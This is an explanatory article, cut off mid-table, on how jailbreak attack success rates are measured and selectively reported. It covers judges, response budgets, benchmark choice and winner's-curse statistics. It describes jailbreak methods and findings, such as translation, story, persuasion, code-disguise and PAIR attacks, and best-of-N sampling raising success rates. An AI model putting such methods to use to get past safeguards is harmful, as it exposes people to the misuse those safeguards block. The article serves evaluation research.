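# Selective reporting of favorable jailbreak benchmarks by AI developers and defense authors

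## How jailbreak resistance is measured and who reports it

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as writing a phishing email or explaining how to build a weapon. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, and many add filters that check inputs and outputs. Outside researchers propose further protections. All these safeguards are called defenses. The usual way to show that a defense works is to attack it with a list of harmful requests and publish the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests for which the attack succeeded.

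That percentage depends on which requests and attacks are used, how many tries are allowed, and what counts as success. The people who publish the number usually make these decisions themselves, and they can often look at the results first. Selective reporting means publishing only some of the results one obtained or could have obtained, and choosing them at least partly because they look good.

### The steps of a test

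*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formally describes the procedure. A tester starts with a set of base requests, each stating a goal, such as getting help to set up a phishing website. An attack method turns each base request into a new prompt by adding text to it or rewording it. The simplest method, sending the request unchanged, serves as a baseline. The prompt goes to the target, which is a model together with its settings: the standing instructions that precede the conversation, the limit on response length, and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. A judge then compares the target's response with the base request and decides whether the attack succeeded.

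The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. The simplest rule looks for refusal phrases and counts any response without one as a success, even if it is off topic or incoherent. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, have a language model rate the response instead. A refusal scores zero, and any other response gets the average of its ratings for how specific and how convincing it is, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Turning these scores into a success rate requires a cut-off. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used 0.5 and found that one type of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time under a refusal-phrase rule but 2.7% of the time under this kind of scoring.

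What remains is to boil the verdicts down to one percentage. In slightly simplified form, the formula that Nguyen and colleagues give is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{there is a } t \le K \text{ with } J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

Here $q_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ requests, $y_{it}$ is the target's $t$-th response to it, and $J$ equals 1 when the judge rates a response a success. $K$ is the response budget, the number of responses an attacker may obtain per request before the attack counts as failed. The bracketed term is 1 if any of the $K$ responses succeeded and 0 otherwise.

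A paper could report any of several figures as "the attack success rate" (ASR) of the same model. In a hypothetical test with ten requests and a budget of five responses per request, the judge marks as harmful four responses to request 1, three to request 2, two to request 3, and one each to requests 4 and 5. The model refuses requests 6 to 10 every time. Five of the ten requests produce at least one harmful response, so the ASR is 50%. If the tester had stopped after the first response to each request, and only requests 1 and 2 had produced a harmful one by then, the ASR would be 20%. Counting responses instead of requests gives 11 out of 50, or 22%. If a stricter judge rejects the single successes on requests 4 and 5 as too vague to help anyone, the ASR at a budget of five drops from 50% to 30%.

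The term "attack success rate" is confusing because it suggests a fraction of attacks, whereas the figure normally gives the fraction of goals that the attacker reached, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the literal meaning, defining the rate for each harmful behavior as the percentage of attack prompts that elicit it. In their review of the literature, Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions are frequently ambiguous and that authors often leave the calculation out of the code they release. Readers usually can't correct for these differences themselves, because converting a best-of-five rate into a first-response rate, for example, requires the verdict on each response, which few readers have.

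A pass-or-fail count also omits how harmful each successful attack was, so two models with an ASR of 10% may differ greatly in the severity of their failures. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions, while only 36 distinguish levels of severity.

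### Bare models and deployed systems

What the tester attacked matters a great deal. Mazeika and colleagues separate model-level defenses, mainly safety training, which change the model's behavior, from system-level defenses, which leave the model unchanged and add something around it, typically a filter on prompts or responses. The engineering consortium MLCommons draws a similar line in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* between "bare models" with no external guardrails and "AI systems" that may include filters and other moderation.

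A filter can block harmful responses that the model would otherwise give, so a system with a filter would be expected to have a lower ASR than the model alone. The system's ASR is closer to what people encounter when they use the model through the developer's own product. If anyone can download the weights, the model's own ASR matters more, because whoever runs them can leave the filter off. A document can mislead readers if it reports one figure under the model's name without stating whether it applies to the model or the system.

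Filters can also cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A system that blocks every request has an ASR of zero but is useless. An ASR reported without the refusal rate for harmless requests therefore does not show how much usefulness was lost to achieve it.

### The choice of benchmarks

A jailbreak benchmark is a fixed set of harmful requests, often with prescribed attacks and a prescribed judge. Four appear frequently in this literature.

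*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* introduced AdvBench in July 2023, with 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce and 500 harmful instructions for it to follow. HarmBench followed in February 2024 with 510 harmful behaviors and a fixed evaluation pipeline, which Mazeika and colleagues used to test 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses. In the same month, Souly and colleagues released StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests with the scoring method described above, which gives credit only for useful answers. In April 2024, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues released JailbreakBench, which pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics so that testers can check for over-refusal. It also has fixed scoring and a public leaderboard.

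*SafetyPrompts* (2024), a systematic review, covers 144 open datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models, and the 2026 review by Yu and colleagues covers 210 benchmarks. The difference doesn't measure growth, because the reviews used different criteria and many of the entries have nothing to do with jailbreaks. *SafetyPrompts* also found that the publications accompanying new models use only a small fraction of the available datasets, and that their selections are highly idiosyncratic. This shows that developers have room to choose, but not that they choose datasets to get good numbers, since habit and convenience would produce the same pattern.

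### What the reporters stand to gain

Developers publish jailbreak results mainly in system cards (some call them model cards), which report the tests run on a model at its release. A low attack success rate reassures customers and regulators, and the company that benefits from it also trained the model, chose the tests and wrote the document. Researchers who propose defenses have a weaker form of the same incentive, because they have to convince reviewers that attacks succeed less often with their defense than without it.

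Researchers who develop jailbreaks want to report high success rates. Souly and colleagues observe that most jailbreak papers claim high effectiveness, often with success rates near 100%, and judge it "perhaps more common than not" for jailbreak developers to exaggerate substantially. They attribute this to the lack of a standard, high-quality benchmark, which left researchers to make their own, and don't allege bad faith. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine distinct evaluation setups in earlier work on automated attacks, with little overlap in the methods compared. They also found several papers in which researchers scored an attack with the same metric it had optimized.

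There is no reason to expect inflated results in attack papers and flattering results in defense papers to cancel out, because they rarely concern the same model under the same conditions. Each side also runs the other side's methods. Defense authors need attacks to test their defense, and the easiest option is to reuse prompts prepared against an undefended model. Chao and colleagues warn that such prompts give only a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate, and that a proper test needs attacks tailored to the defense. Tailoring the attacks takes extra work and tends to make the defense authors' own results look worse.

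### What counts as selective reporting

Selective reporting includes choosing which benchmarks to run as well as withholding finished results. A developer reports selectively if it runs five benchmarks and publishes only the two best results, or if it runs only two benchmarks because its earlier models did well on them. Three related practices are distinct from selective reporting.

Training on a benchmark can make its scores misleading even when a developer publishes every result in full. Yu and colleagues note that models trained on ever larger parts of the internet may already have seen the test items. Such a model can get a low ASR because it was trained on the same requests. To limit this, Mazeika and colleagues forbid tuning on the 410 behaviors in HarmBench's test set and offer 100 others for development, and MLCommons keeps half its prompts private, according to its *What is the AILuminate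 benchmark?*. Neither measure would stop anyone from omitting a bad score, so selective reporting needs a different remedy.

The federal rule on research misconduct, published by the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI, 2025), defines fabrication as inventing results. Selective reporting can involve only true numbers, so it need not be fabrication. It is harder to distinguish from falsification, which the rule also counts as misconduct and which includes omitting results "such that the research is not accurately represented in the research record". An extreme case of selective reporting could fit that wording. But a finding of misconduct also requires a significant departure from the accepted practices of the research community, and proof that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Authors in this field routinely pick their own benchmarks, so doing so is hardly a departure.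 The rule also applies only to research supported by the US Public Health Service, so it doesn't cover the typical system card.

Some omissions have good reasons. A test is saturated when every serious model scores close to the best possible result, so it can't distinguish a strong defense from a weak one. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 AdvBench requests without any attack to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, none succeeded under any of their three judges. That main comparison allowed one response per request, and the success rate rose above zero when the researchers allowed a hundred. A reporter who drops a saturated test gives up a flattering number, which is some evidence of good faith. Flaws in a benchmark can also justify an omission. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 AdvBench prompts they examined ask for bomb-making instructions. These near-duplicates are a flaw however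 well a model scores, so a reporter can legitimately exclude them if they explain why and do so for every model.

A reporter may notice the duplicates only after a bad result. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) discusses this situation in psychology, and its argument applies here with little change. The paper distinguishes "fishing", where a researcher runs many analyses and reports the best, from a problem it describes as much more common, where a researcher runs a single analysis but would have run a different one had the data come out differently. For example, a team measures an attack success rate (ASR) of 30%, reads through the supposed successes, finds that the judge has counted a lot of harmless text as harmful, and switches to a better judge. Each step is sensible, but if the first figure had been 3%, the team would not have looked for the judge's mistakes, including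 harmful responses it had missed. The team can still truthfully say that it didn't compare judges and pick the most favorable one.

This is why outsiders can rarely establish intent. They would have to know what the team would have done with a result it never got, and the team may not know either. Outsiders also can't see unpublished results, and nearly any omission has a possible innocent explanation, such as cost or a deadline. Gelman (2018), in *People are missing the point on Wansink*, adds that focusing on misdeeds is itself harmful, because critics end up accusing honest people of cheating, and honest people conclude that their work must be fine because they aren't cheating.

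Selective reporting misleads readers just as much when it is unintentional. FORRT's open-science glossary entry *Garden of forking paths* makes the general point that unintentional practices can have the same effect as deliberate ones. Suppose a model has an ASR of 5% on one benchmark and 40% on another equally good one, and its system card reports only the 5%. A hospital deciding whether to let patients use the model would underestimate how easily it can be jailbroken, whether the developer hid the 40% on purpose or sincerely rejected the second benchmark over a flaw that nobody would have looked for if the result had been good.

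## What theory says about choosing among many results

Publishing only the best of several results biases the published figure, even if the tester ran every test honestly. The bias, which can be calculated in simple cases, depends mainly on how many results the tester could choose from and how much those results vary.

### The lowest of N results

Suppose a developer tests a model on N benchmarks and publishes only the lowest ASR. Across the benchmarks the developer might have used, the model's true ASR averages 30%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, because some benchmarks have blunter requests or weaker attacks than others. Each benchmark contains only 100 requests, so the measured rates also vary by chance. At a true rate of 30%, this sampling error has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 points. The two sources of variation are independent, so their variances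 add, and the measured results have a standard deviation of √(8² + 4.6²), or about 9.2 points.

If F(x) is the chance that a single result is x or lower, the chance that all N results are above x is (1 − F(x))^N, which shrinks quickly as N grows. For independent, normally distributed results, the expected lowest is

$$E[\text{lowest of } N] = \mu - c_N\,\sigma, \qquad c_N = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

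Here μ is the model's average result (30%), σ is the standard deviation of the measured results (9.2 points), and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The integral, c_N, is the expected largest of N standard normal draws and a special case of the one in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). By symmetry, the expected lowest is equally far below the average. Since c₅ is about 1.16 and c₁₀ about 1.54, the expected lowest result is about 19% among five results and about 16% among ten.

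Most of the bias comes from the first few extra benchmarks. Going from one benchmark to five lowers the expected figure by almost 11 points, while going from ten to twenty lowers it by only 3. Researchers have simulated the same mechanism for Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between models' answers.

The formula assumes that success rates follow a normal distribution, which allows impossible negative values. This hardly matters when the average is 30%, because zero is more than three standard deviations away. But the formula breaks down for a model that averages 3%. The lowest of ten results could easily be exactly 0%, and the bias could never exceed 3 points. Even a bias that small could matter, because readers would interpret "no attack succeeded" very differently from "one in 33 did".

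Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Benchmarks share requests, attacks and judges, so a model that does well on one will often do well on others that overlap with it. Correlated results lie closer together, so choosing among them makes less difference. If every pair of results has the same correlation ρ and the overall spread stays the same, σ in the formula becomes σ√(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5 the expected lowest of ten rises from 16% to 20%, and at ρ = 1 all ten results are identical. *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio* (2019), which deals with picking the best of many investments, cites Slepian's lemma, the general result that the largest of several normal variables with fixed means and variances tends to get smaller as their correlations increase.

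*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) handles correlation differently, by converting the N results into a smaller "effective" number, which is N² divided by the sum of all squared entries of the correlation matrix. Ten results with pairwise correlations of 0.5 then count as about three. This is only a rough guide, since the expected lowest of three independent results would be 22% rather than 20%.

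### Why rerunning the published test does not expose the selection

A sceptical reader might rerun the benchmark that the developer published. In the example with ten benchmarks, the rerun would give about 19%, close to the published 16% and far from the average of 30%.

The reason is that most of the gap is real. For normal variables, the expected true rate on a benchmark with measured result x is

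$$E[\text{true rate} \mid x] = \mu + \frac{8^2}{8^2 + 4.6^2}\,(x - \mu)$$

The fraction is about 0.75, so nearly 11 of the 14 points between 16% and 30% reflect a real difference between this benchmark and the others. The remaining 3 or 4 points are luck and should disappear in a rerun.

| Benchmarks run | Expected lowest result | Expected result when rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 25% | 26% |
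| 5 | 19% | 22% |
| 10 | 16% | 19% |
| 20 | 13% | 17% |

An increase from 16% to 19% is smaller than the sampling error of a single test, so it would not count as a failed replication. A sceptic should expect an increase this large only when testing 100 new requests of the same kind. Reusing the original 100 preserves any luck that came from those requests, so the result should on average fall between 16% and 19%.

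Larger benchmarks wouldn't help much either. With 10,000 requests each, sampling error would almost vanish, but the expected lowest of ten results would still be about 18%. That result would also have a very narrow confidence interval, which might make it more convincing.

Statisticians call the overestimation of a selected result the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, lists several ways to define it. One is the difference between the selected option's estimate and its own true mean, which in the example is the 3 or 4 points of luck. Another is the difference between the best estimate and the best true mean, here about 2 points. Both suit an experimenter who is going to use the winning option. But a hospital choosing a model will receive whatever requests its patients send, not just the kind in the winning benchmark, so the relevant error is closer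 to the full 14 points.

### The response budget

The response budget K gives a reporter another way to move the rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P(\text{success within } K) = 1 - (1-p)^K$$

If each independent attempt to jailbreak a model has a 1% chance of success, Nguyen and colleagues calculate that the chance of at least one success is 1% for a single attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and about 98% for 400, although the model is equally safe in all three cases.

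They point out that adaptive attacks needn't fit the formula, because each attempt learns from the last. The formula also applies to a single request, so putting a benchmark's average into it can greatly overstate the ASR. For example, two models might both give harmful responses 1% of the time. The first has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt at any request, so its ASR at a budget of 90 attempts is 60%. The second always complies with one request in a hundred and never with the others, so its ASR stays at 1% however often the attacker tries. Because (1 − p)^K is a convex function of p, applying the formula to an average never understates the ASR.

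Real models lie somewhere in between. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. With parameters a and b, they derive for large budgets

$$\mathrm{ASR}_K \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,K^{-a}$$

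where Γ is the gamma function. The parameter a controls how fast the ASR climbs, and it depends on how many requests have a chance of success near zero. If there are many, a is small and the climb is slow.

Rankings can therefore change with the number of attempts allowed per request. Feng and colleagues ran two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, using HarmBench's requests and judge. The attack that did worse with one attempt had overtaken the other by 15 attempts. The same mathematics applies to two models under one attack, so a developer may be able to pick a number of attempts at which its model comes out ahead. The expense of running many attempts is a weak excuse for publishing only the single-attempt figure, because ASR at high attempt counts can be estimated from fewer attempts. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the ASR at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 points,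 against 12.04 for a simpler method.

### How the choices multiply

Four benchmarks, three judges and three budgets give a reporter 36 possible figures for the same model. The figures are correlated, so the best of them won't be as extreme as the best of 36 independent results. But the reporter can also pick a favorable setting in advance, because anyone in the field knows that a budget of one always gives the lowest ASR.

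The effects also multiply. In the following invented example, a lenient judge accepts twice as many responses as a strict one, and a model is three times as likely to fail on benchmark B as on benchmark A. For simplicity, all requests on a benchmark are equally difficult.

| Benchmark and judge | ASR, one response | ASR, 50 responses |
|---|---|---|
| A, strict | 1% | 39.5% |
| A, lenient | 2% | 63.6% |
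| B, strict | 3% | 78.2% |
| B, lenient | 6% | 95.5% |

With one response per request, the factors of two and three combine into a factor of six. Varying the budget as well widens the range, so a reporter could defend any ASR from 1% to 95.5% for the same model.

Judges' mistakes also add up over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues consider a judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes. If its mistakes are independent and it scores 50 responses per request, the measured ASR will be about 39.5% even if the model never gave a harmful response. The first row of the table has the same figure, but there the harmful responses are real. A low error rate on single responses therefore doesn't show that a judge is accurate enough for many attempts per request, and a developer who rejects a bad best-of-50 result as judge error may well be right.

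Attack settings give authors even more results to choose from. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran one attack on the open model Mistral-7B with 36 combinations of two settings, keeping the 100 HarmBench requests and the judge fixed. The best combination succeeded on 81% of the requests, the average was 15.9%, and 15 combinations never succeeded. An attack author could report the 81%, while a defense author who tried just two combinations at random would have a two-in-three chance of finding at least one with an ASR of 0%. The results are far from normally distributed, so the best-of-N formula would be of little use here.

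Maple and colleagues want researchers to report the attack success rate for every configuration tested, along with the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeded. On Mistral-7B that share was 100%, so even the best configuration's success rate understated what a persistent attacker could achieve. They argue that the extra reporting takes little work, since anyone who reports a best case must already have run the other configurations.

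### What an attack success rate estimates

The examples so far treat all these figures as versions of one number. Chouldechova and colleagues ask whether they are, using measurement theory from the social sciences. They treat a measured ASR as an estimate of an underlying quantity, the estimand. Three things define it: the criterion for a successful attack, the population of harmful goals that the test requests represent, and the conditions under which the attacker works, such as the number of attempts.

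They argue that two attack success rates (ASRs) can be meaningfully compared if two conditions hold. The first is conceptual coherence, which requires that it make sense to compare the estimands, the quantities the ASRs are meant to estimate. As an analogy for a comparison that fails this condition, they describe a clinical trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Adding patients would not make that comparison meaningful. The second condition is measurement validity, which requires that the tests actually measure the estimands. This depends on the requests and the judge.

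A well-known jailbreak paper reported an attack success rate of 89% for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an older attack. The new attack's score came from choosing among 392 responses per request, while the older attack's score came from a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries 98% of the time, so the comparison shows little about which attack is better.

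Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the number of tries. The original authors had varied the temperature and other sampling settings, and concluded that some settings make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the single-response ASR stayed around 20% under all but the most random settings, while the ASR over 49 responses rose clearly as the settings became more random. Randomness made success less likely on many requests, but it raised the chance of success on others from practically zero to a small one, and even a small chance per try makes at least one success in 49 tries much more likely.

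They then sent 160 requests to the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature. The ASR was 83%. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with one response each, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods given about 50 tries. Most of the other methods were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that much of the apparent power of sophisticated jailbreaks came from the number of tries. A developer can use the same effect to make its own model look safer, by comparing that model's single-response rate with a rival's best-of-50 rate.

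Validity can fail even when the estimands match. Some of the "harmful" requests in that set of 160 are not harmful, including one that asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests on political activities against the OpenAI policy that the category was meant to reflect. They found that answering would clearly violate the policy for one request, would be borderline for seven and would be clearly acceptable for two. A model that answers such requests gets a worse ASR without being less safe. A developer would therefore have a good reason to leave the benchmark out, but would also benefit from doing so.

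The judge can distort a comparison in a less visible way. If p is the true success rate, the expected ASR with one response per request is

$$E[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot p + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-p)$$

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In the paper's example, attacks on systems A and B both truly succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of the responses from each correctly. Yet the expected ASR is 46% for A and 60% for B. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% for A, compared with 90% and 30% for B. The judge's errors are mostly missed successes on A and mostly false positives on B, a difference that accuracy doesn't measure.

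So a developer could, deliberately or accidentally, choose a judge with respectable overall accuracy that is lenient toward its own model's style of answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that real judges can differ by far more than those in this example. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers report the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack. They also warn that standardizing the whole procedure isn't enough, since a shared judge can still favor one system.

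When a developer publishes the lowest of ten results, the 16% is a fairly good estimate of the model's true rate on that benchmark, which is 19%. It misleads readers who take it for the rate on harmful requests in general, which is a different estimand.

### What statistical corrections can repair

Statisticians have long studied the problem of running many tests and noticing the most striking result. If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each of the ten has to meet a 0.5% threshold.

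This correction works well against lucky results. Suppose all ten benchmarks had the same true rate of 30%. The lowest result would be around 23% by chance. Without the correction, the developer could claim a rate below 30% for any result under about 22.5%, and the lowest result would fall under that in roughly four cases out of ten. The correction lowers the threshold to about 18%, which makes false claims rare.

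In the original example, however, the benchmarks really do differ, and the expected lowest result of 16% correctly passes even the corrected test, because the model's true rate on that benchmark is below 30%. The correction guards against mistaking luck for a difference, but it doesn't stop a developer from reporting only a benchmark on which the model really is hard to jailbreak.

The same issue arises when a release document compares a new model with many rivals. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that K models make K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten models. If all ten were equally safe, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two false differences on average, and a developer could present either as its main result.

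More refined methods estimate the winner's true rate. *MUSE* (2025) surveys several, including shrinkage, which pulls an extreme result toward the average of the others. Shrinkage would raise the published 16% to about 19%, the same result as a rerun. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) constructs confidence intervals for a selected winner that are valid however the candidates depend on one another. This method would suit overlapping benchmarks but, like shrinkage, would estimate only the winner's own true rate.

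A related method applies when defense authors tune a filter or a set of instructions on a benchmark and then report the best version's score on the same requests. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start with the complete shortlist of versions left after tuning and a separate pool of test items. They split the pool at random, use one part to decide how much weight each version gets, score the weighted result on the other part, and average the scores over many splits. In their experiments, which used a general knowledge benchmark rather than jailbreaks, the winner's score could overstate performance enough to change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped. The method removes the advantage of choosing and scoring on the same items, but not any advantage gained by choosing a favorable benchmark.

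To get from 16% back to 30%, readers need information about the results they didn't see. Publishing all ten would be enough, because their average would be about 30% with a standard error of 3 points. If readers know only how many results there were and roughly how much they varied, they can still adjust for the selection. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) develops a correction of this kind for investment strategies, whose inventors may test thousands and show clients the best. The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to risk, and the correction compares a strategy's ratio with the ratio expected from the best of N worthless strategies. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) applies it with a ledger of every trial. After 545 trials, one strategy needed a daily Sharpe ratio above 0.26, rather than above zero, to count as better than luck. A later study brought the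 ledger to 1,620 trials, which raised the threshold again.

For jailbreaks, the equivalent is to add c_N σ back to the published rate. For a published rate of 16% and the spread from the example, the estimated average is 16% if the developer ran one benchmark, about 27% if it published the best of five, 30% for the best of ten and 33% for the best of twenty. Two models with the same published rate can therefore have average rates that differ by a factor of two, and readers can't tell them apart from that figure alone. *Machine Learning*, a page from the investment firm AQR, calls disclosing the discarded results the key to the problem.

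Even an honest count of trials can be too low. In what Gelman and Loken call the "garden of forking paths", a team runs only one analysis but would have chosen a different one if the data had been different. That team would truthfully record a single trial, so correcting for the number of trials would not change its result.

Outsiders usually can't tell from published scores how many results there were to choose from. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected the scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, including mathematics tests such as AIME. Only 10.3% of the possible pairs of configuration and benchmark had a score. A missing score may mean that the developer never ran the test, that the benchmark didn't exist yet, or that the result was bad.

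## Experiments that change the judge or the attack settings

Several research teams have measured how much one model's results on the same harmful requests vary with the judge, the attack's settings or the number of attempts. Most of them wanted to know whether published attacks are as strong as they look. Their tables also show how low an attack success rate (ASR) a developer could report for its own model.

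### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks against three small open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna (7 billion parameters each) and Qwen3 (8 billion). The attacks included translation into rarely used languages, fictional stories, persuasion and automated rephrasing. They sent each model a 50-request subset of AdvBench that avoids near-duplicates, both unchanged and under each attack. Scoring the responses with three judges gave 81 success rates.

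The first judge was a keyword rule that looks only for refusal phrases. The second was a classifier that other researchers had trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The third, the rubric judge, was the language model Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's instructions, which reward specific and convincing answers.

Results differed most between judges for the translation attack. Across 150 cases (50 requests on each of three models), its attack success rate was 96.0% under the keyword rule, 62.7% under the classifier and 2.7% under the rubric judge. It was the most successful of the eight attacks under the first two judges and the least successful under the rubric judge.

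To find out why, the team read one final response from Vicuna for each request. In 31 of the 50, Vicuna had translated the request back into English instead of answering it. For example, when asked for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer, it returned a garbled restatement of the request. The keyword rule counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, while StrongREJECT's instructions tell the judge to treat a response with nothing useful in it as a refusal. The attack also used four languages, and the keyword rule counted a success if any of the four responses lacked a refusal phrase. On Vicuna, the keyword rule found 50 successes and the rubric judge found 3, so back-translation could explain about two thirds of the gap. The paper doesn't say what was wrong with the other responses.

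The classifier sometimes gives a lower success rate than the rubric judge, and the rubric judge sometimes gives a higher one than keyword matching. For the story attack, the classifier found no successes, while the rubric judge found 56 in 150 (37.3%). Persuasion succeeded in 52.7% of cases under the rubric judge and 6.7% under the classifier. On Vicuna, persuasion succeeded for 100% of requests under the rubric judge and 92% under the keyword rule, so for four requests, every response contained a refusal phrase but the rubric judge still rated at least one as useful.

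The 100% result for Vicuna looks suspicious. The average rubric score is exactly 1, so the judge gave top marks for both specificity and convincingness on all 50 requests. Vicuna is a weak model, and Qwen3-30B wrote the persuasive prompts and also judged their results. The paper lists this double role as a limitation.

Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for individual responses, so they can show that the judges disagree but not which one is right. They ran the full experiment once and don't claim that any difference is statistically significant. A gap of 93 points over 150 cases is still far too large to come from an unlucky sample of requests. Many smaller differences mean little, such as the one between the rubric judge's 30% for the story attack on Llama 2 and its 32% for the same attack on Vicuna.

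### Rearranged and repeated attempts

The ranking of two attacks on Vicuna reversed when the team reorganized the attempts. In the main experiment, the story attack got one response per request and succeeded on 32% of requests under the rubric judge. The rewriting attack, which repeatedly rephrases a request, succeeded on 64%, but it ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, so it could get up to 25 responses.

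In the second arrangement, each attack could obtain at most five responses per request. The story attack rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%, which turned a 32-point lead for rewriting into a 50-point lead for the story attack. Rewriting also lost four of its five starting points. Since each rephrasing builds on the previous one, fewer starting points limit which prompts the attack can reach. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of the response limit. Even with equal numbers of responses, the two attacks didn't use equal computation, because rewriting needs extra model calls to rephrase and check its prompts.

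In another experiment, the team used no attack and sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 unchanged, 100 times, at the default temperature of the software they were using. The ASR was 0% with one response per request, but with 100 responses it rose to 100% under the keyword rule, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric judge. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

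Judge errors alone could produce even the 50%, since an independent false positive rate of just 0.7% per response would be enough over 100 responses. The paper's best evidence against this is a manual check, which found at least one real success for about 42% of the requests and mostly confirmed the successes the rubric judge had accepted. Nguyen and colleagues call the 42% an informal observation because it relies on one author's subjective criteria. If it is roughly right, most of the increase from 0% to 50% came from harmful answers that a single attempt would have missed.

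### Thirty-six settings of one attack

Maple and colleagues ran an attack that disguises a request in a code. They varied how much of the text the code changes and how many examples of the code the model receives first, trying six values of each for a total of 36 combinations.

The paper proposes two measures to accompany the best result. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) shows how far the best setting is from the average one, and Union Coverage (UC) shows how many requests succeed under at least one setting:

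$$\mathrm{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}} \qquad \mathrm{UC} = \frac{\text{requests on which at least one setting succeeds}}{\text{all requests tested}}$$

VSM is 0 if all settings do equally well and approaches 1 if one setting does far better than the rest. For Mistral-7B, VSM is (81 − 15.9) / 81, or about 0.80, and UC is 100%. The six most successful settings together covered 95 requests, and the other 30 added the last five.

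| Model | Settings with 0% | Mean ASR | Best ASR | VSM | UC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24 of 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 15 of 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 of 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 0.84 | 43% |

Both measures depend on which settings the researchers include. On Mistral-7B, the six most successful settings have a mean ASR of 65.7%, and VSM for those six alone would be 0.19. Including the other 30, which have a mean of 6.0%, raises it to 0.80. An attack author could get a low VSM by testing only promising settings, and a critic could get a high one by adding useless settings. Readers could notice this if papers listed every setting tested, as Maple and colleagues recommend.

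The definition of the first setting also implies that all six of these settings leave every letter of the request unchanged. If so, the 81% was measured on undisguised requests, each preceded by one example. The paper gives no success rate for the plain requests, so readers can't tell how much the attack added.

Another weakness of UC is that 36 settings mean 36 attempts per request, so some of the coverage may come simply from trying more often. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend comparing any best-of-many result with the same number of attempts at the unchanged request, but that comparison is missing here. Judge errors could also add up over 36 attempts, though they probably didn't add much, since the judge found no successes in 1,500 responses at 15 settings.

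PAIR, a second attack in which one language model repeatedly revises prompts for another, gave less extreme results. Across three prompt templates and up to three rounds of revision, its ASR on Mistral-7B ranged from 17% to 69%, with a mean of 39.7% and a VSM of 0.425. Together, the three templates succeeded on 88% of the requests.

According to the paper, the best ASR is worth reporting but leaves out requests that would succeed only under other settings. This answers the objection that the best case is the right result to report because it shows what an attacker can do.

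### The same results from a developer's side

A developer would look for the lowest figures in these tables. Each average below comes from the rates Nguyen and colleagues published and covers all eight attacks on 50 requests.

| Model | Keyword rule | Classifier | Rubric judge |
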